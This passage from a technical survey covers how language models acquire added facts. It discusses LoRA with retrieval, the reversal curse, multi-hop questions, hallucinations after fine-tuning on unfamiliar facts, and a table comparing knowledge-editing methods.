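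Combining training with text in the prompt does not always help. In the table from Ovadia and colleagues, the models did worse with training and retrieval than with retrieval alone. Back and colleagues trained a LoRA for each part of a long text and merged the three that best matched the question. Using the merged LoRA along with the full text raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on NarrativeQA, a test about books and film scripts, from 33.8 to 38.8. On QuALITY, the set of stories and articles, the score fell slightly, from 70.2 to 69.2. A single LoRA for the whole text lowered the QuALITY score to 64.1.

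### New wordings and reversed questions

A model may recite a fact in the form it learned but be unable to use it in any other. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of invented people. When each person had one biography, Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 96% of the time in the wording it had trained on and 14% of the time in a new wording. With five differently worded biographies per person, accuracy was about 95% in both cases.

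Their analysis of a simplified one-layer model suggests why. During training, the model learns to attend most to words that narrow down the answer. If a phrasing always occurs with the same answer, it is as good a clue as the person's name. Once the same phrasing occurs with many people and many answers, it no longer narrows down the answer, so the model has to rely on the name.

Reversed questions are harder. After learning "A is B", a model may fail to infer "B is A", which Berglund and colleagues (2023) named the "reversal curse". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test must use statements whose inverse is also true. A model that learns that Dublin is the capital of Ireland should be able to name the capital of Ireland, but "an oak is a tree" does not imply that a tree is an oak.

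Large models still have more trouble recalling facts in reverse, though the weakness is less severe. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. The study concludes that the models store the association in both directions and that the problem is only in recalling it. But a list of options lets a model work forwards. To answer "Which country has Dublin as its capital?", it can go through the countries offered and recall the capital of each. The multiple-choice result therefore does not prove that the model stores the reverse link.

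Other evidence suggests that models learn a fact and its reverse as two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) studies training that hides words throughout a sentence and has the model restore them. Models trained this way pass reversal tests only if the training sometimes hides the name that the reversed question asks for; otherwise, accuracy is 0%. Even in the models that pass, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse remain far apart.

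*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, as with ROME, a reversed question can keep its old answer after an edit, even in models that attend in both directions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* that this is not inevitable. They trained models from scratch on invented knowledge graphs, and some developed hidden states that represented a relation and its inverse consistently. Those models could infer reversed facts, and their edits carried over to related facts. But a method that adds facts to an existing model has to work with the hidden states that ordinary pretraining produced.

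For such methods, it is safer to train on both directions, or to store each triple under both names in a key-value bank, which doubles the bank's size. Text in the prompt doesn't need this, because the sentence contains both names and attention can start from either. None of the comparisons above includes a separate score for reversed questions.

### Questions that join two facts

Half of the news questions written by Tang and colleagues require two or more facts from the same article. On these questions, the adapters raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 18.0 to only 19.0. The model scored 65.7 with text in the prompt and 74.3 with both the text and the adapters. On questions about one fact, the adapters raised its score from 13.7 to 21.7.

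Splitting a document makes joining facts harder still. On NarrativeQA, where the evidence is often in different chapters, Back and colleagues compared one LoRA for the whole text with one per part. The single LoRA scored higher in all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it scored 27.1, against 22.4 for the best three parts merged. On QuALITY, where the evidence is more often in one place, the merged parts matched or beat the single LoRA in three of the four models.

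The research on recall suggests a reason. To answer in one step who is mayor of the city where someone was born, the model must recall the city in a low enough layer to look up its mayor in a higher one. If the city is an added fact that appears only near the last layer, it comes too late for the model to look up the mayor. Tang and colleagues measured how much each feed-forward layer changes the predicted word, and found that their adapters act mostly in the upper layers. If the model writes out the city first, it can look up the mayor as a separate question, but it must still recall both facts correctly.

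### False answers after training on unfamiliar facts

Adding facts can also make a model less reliable on facts it had already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions from Wikidata by how often Google's PaLM 2 answered them correctly under ten prompts. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in many randomly sampled answers. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

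The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm came only once it had learned them. A simple formula fits the accuracy on the other questions well ($R^2=0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The formula gives 44.2% when the model has learned a full set of known facts, and 28.6% for a full set of unknown facts. When a model was trained only on unknown facts and training stopped early, it correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had always got right before. When training continued until it had learned every example, that fell to 55.8%.

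Researchers have proposed several explanations, including that training on answers the model cannot derive from its knowledge may teach it to guess, and that new facts may use up limited capacity. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. This resembles the behavior of the adapted model that answered "Alençon" to thousands of questions.

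*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with invented places. Some had names made from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned the country of every place equally well. After training on a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. With codes, it dropped by at most 4 points. Neither guessing nor limited capacity explains this difference, because the number of new facts and the form of the answers were the same in both cases.

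Kaplan and colleagues explain it with the arithmetic of a Hebbian memory. If $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the keys of the two places, one training step on the new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for the old place by

$$\eta\;\big(u_y\cdot(u_{\text{new}}-\bar u)\big)\;\big(k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ are the output vectors of $y$ and the new answer, and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the keys. With 10,000 facts and four kinds of name, the losses rose in step with this overlap, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for realistic names. Tests that use random codes for their new facts will therefore underestimate forgetting.

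In their main experiment on real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points. LoRA did not prevent most of this loss at any rank they tried. Training only the attention layers prevented most of it, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, worked best, reducing the loss to about 2 points while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in some of the old training data also helps, whereas penalties on changing the weights only slow the forgetting.

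### Adding, removing and tracing facts

For a system that has to stay correct, it also matters how easily knowledge can be removed and whether it can be traced to its source. Detaching a whole adapter or cartridge is instant, but removing one sentence's content means remaking the adapter or cartridge. Huang and colleagues warn that a document from an untrusted source can enter a memory and later come back as trusted knowledge, because current memory systems don't record where entries came from. The table rates the main methods on these points, using results from this and earlier sections.

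| Method | Work to add knowledge | Cost per question | Removing one fact | Tracing an answer | Effect on other knowledge and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Index the text | Grows with the text, less with a saved cache | Edit the text | To the passage | Weights unchanged, but wrong passages mislead |
| Compaction | Read the text and fit a smaller cache | Attention over the smaller cache | Make the cache again | To the document | None found |
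| Cartridge | Write questions and train | Attention over the smaller cache | Train again | To the document | 6% loss in Qwen3-8B, far more in Gemma |
| Bank of encoded triples | One encoder pass per triple | Grows with the bank, less with a search | Delete the entry | To the entry with the most weight | Wrong refusals as the bank grows |
| LoRA trained on a document | Write questions and train | The question, plus loading and merging | Train again | To the document, less clearly after merging | Skills largely intact, known facts at risk |
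| LoRA from a hypernetwork | One pass, after long training of the hypernetwork | The question, plus loading | Generate it again | To the document | Can disrupt unrelated answers |
| GRACE entries | Store a key and train a value | A search of the keys | Delete the entry, if no other fact shares it | To the entry | Small |
| Memory layer with selected updates | Train a few slots | A fixed number of slots | No direct way | No direct way | Small compared with LoRA |
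| Full fine-tuning | Train all weights | The question only | No direct way | No direct way | Severe |
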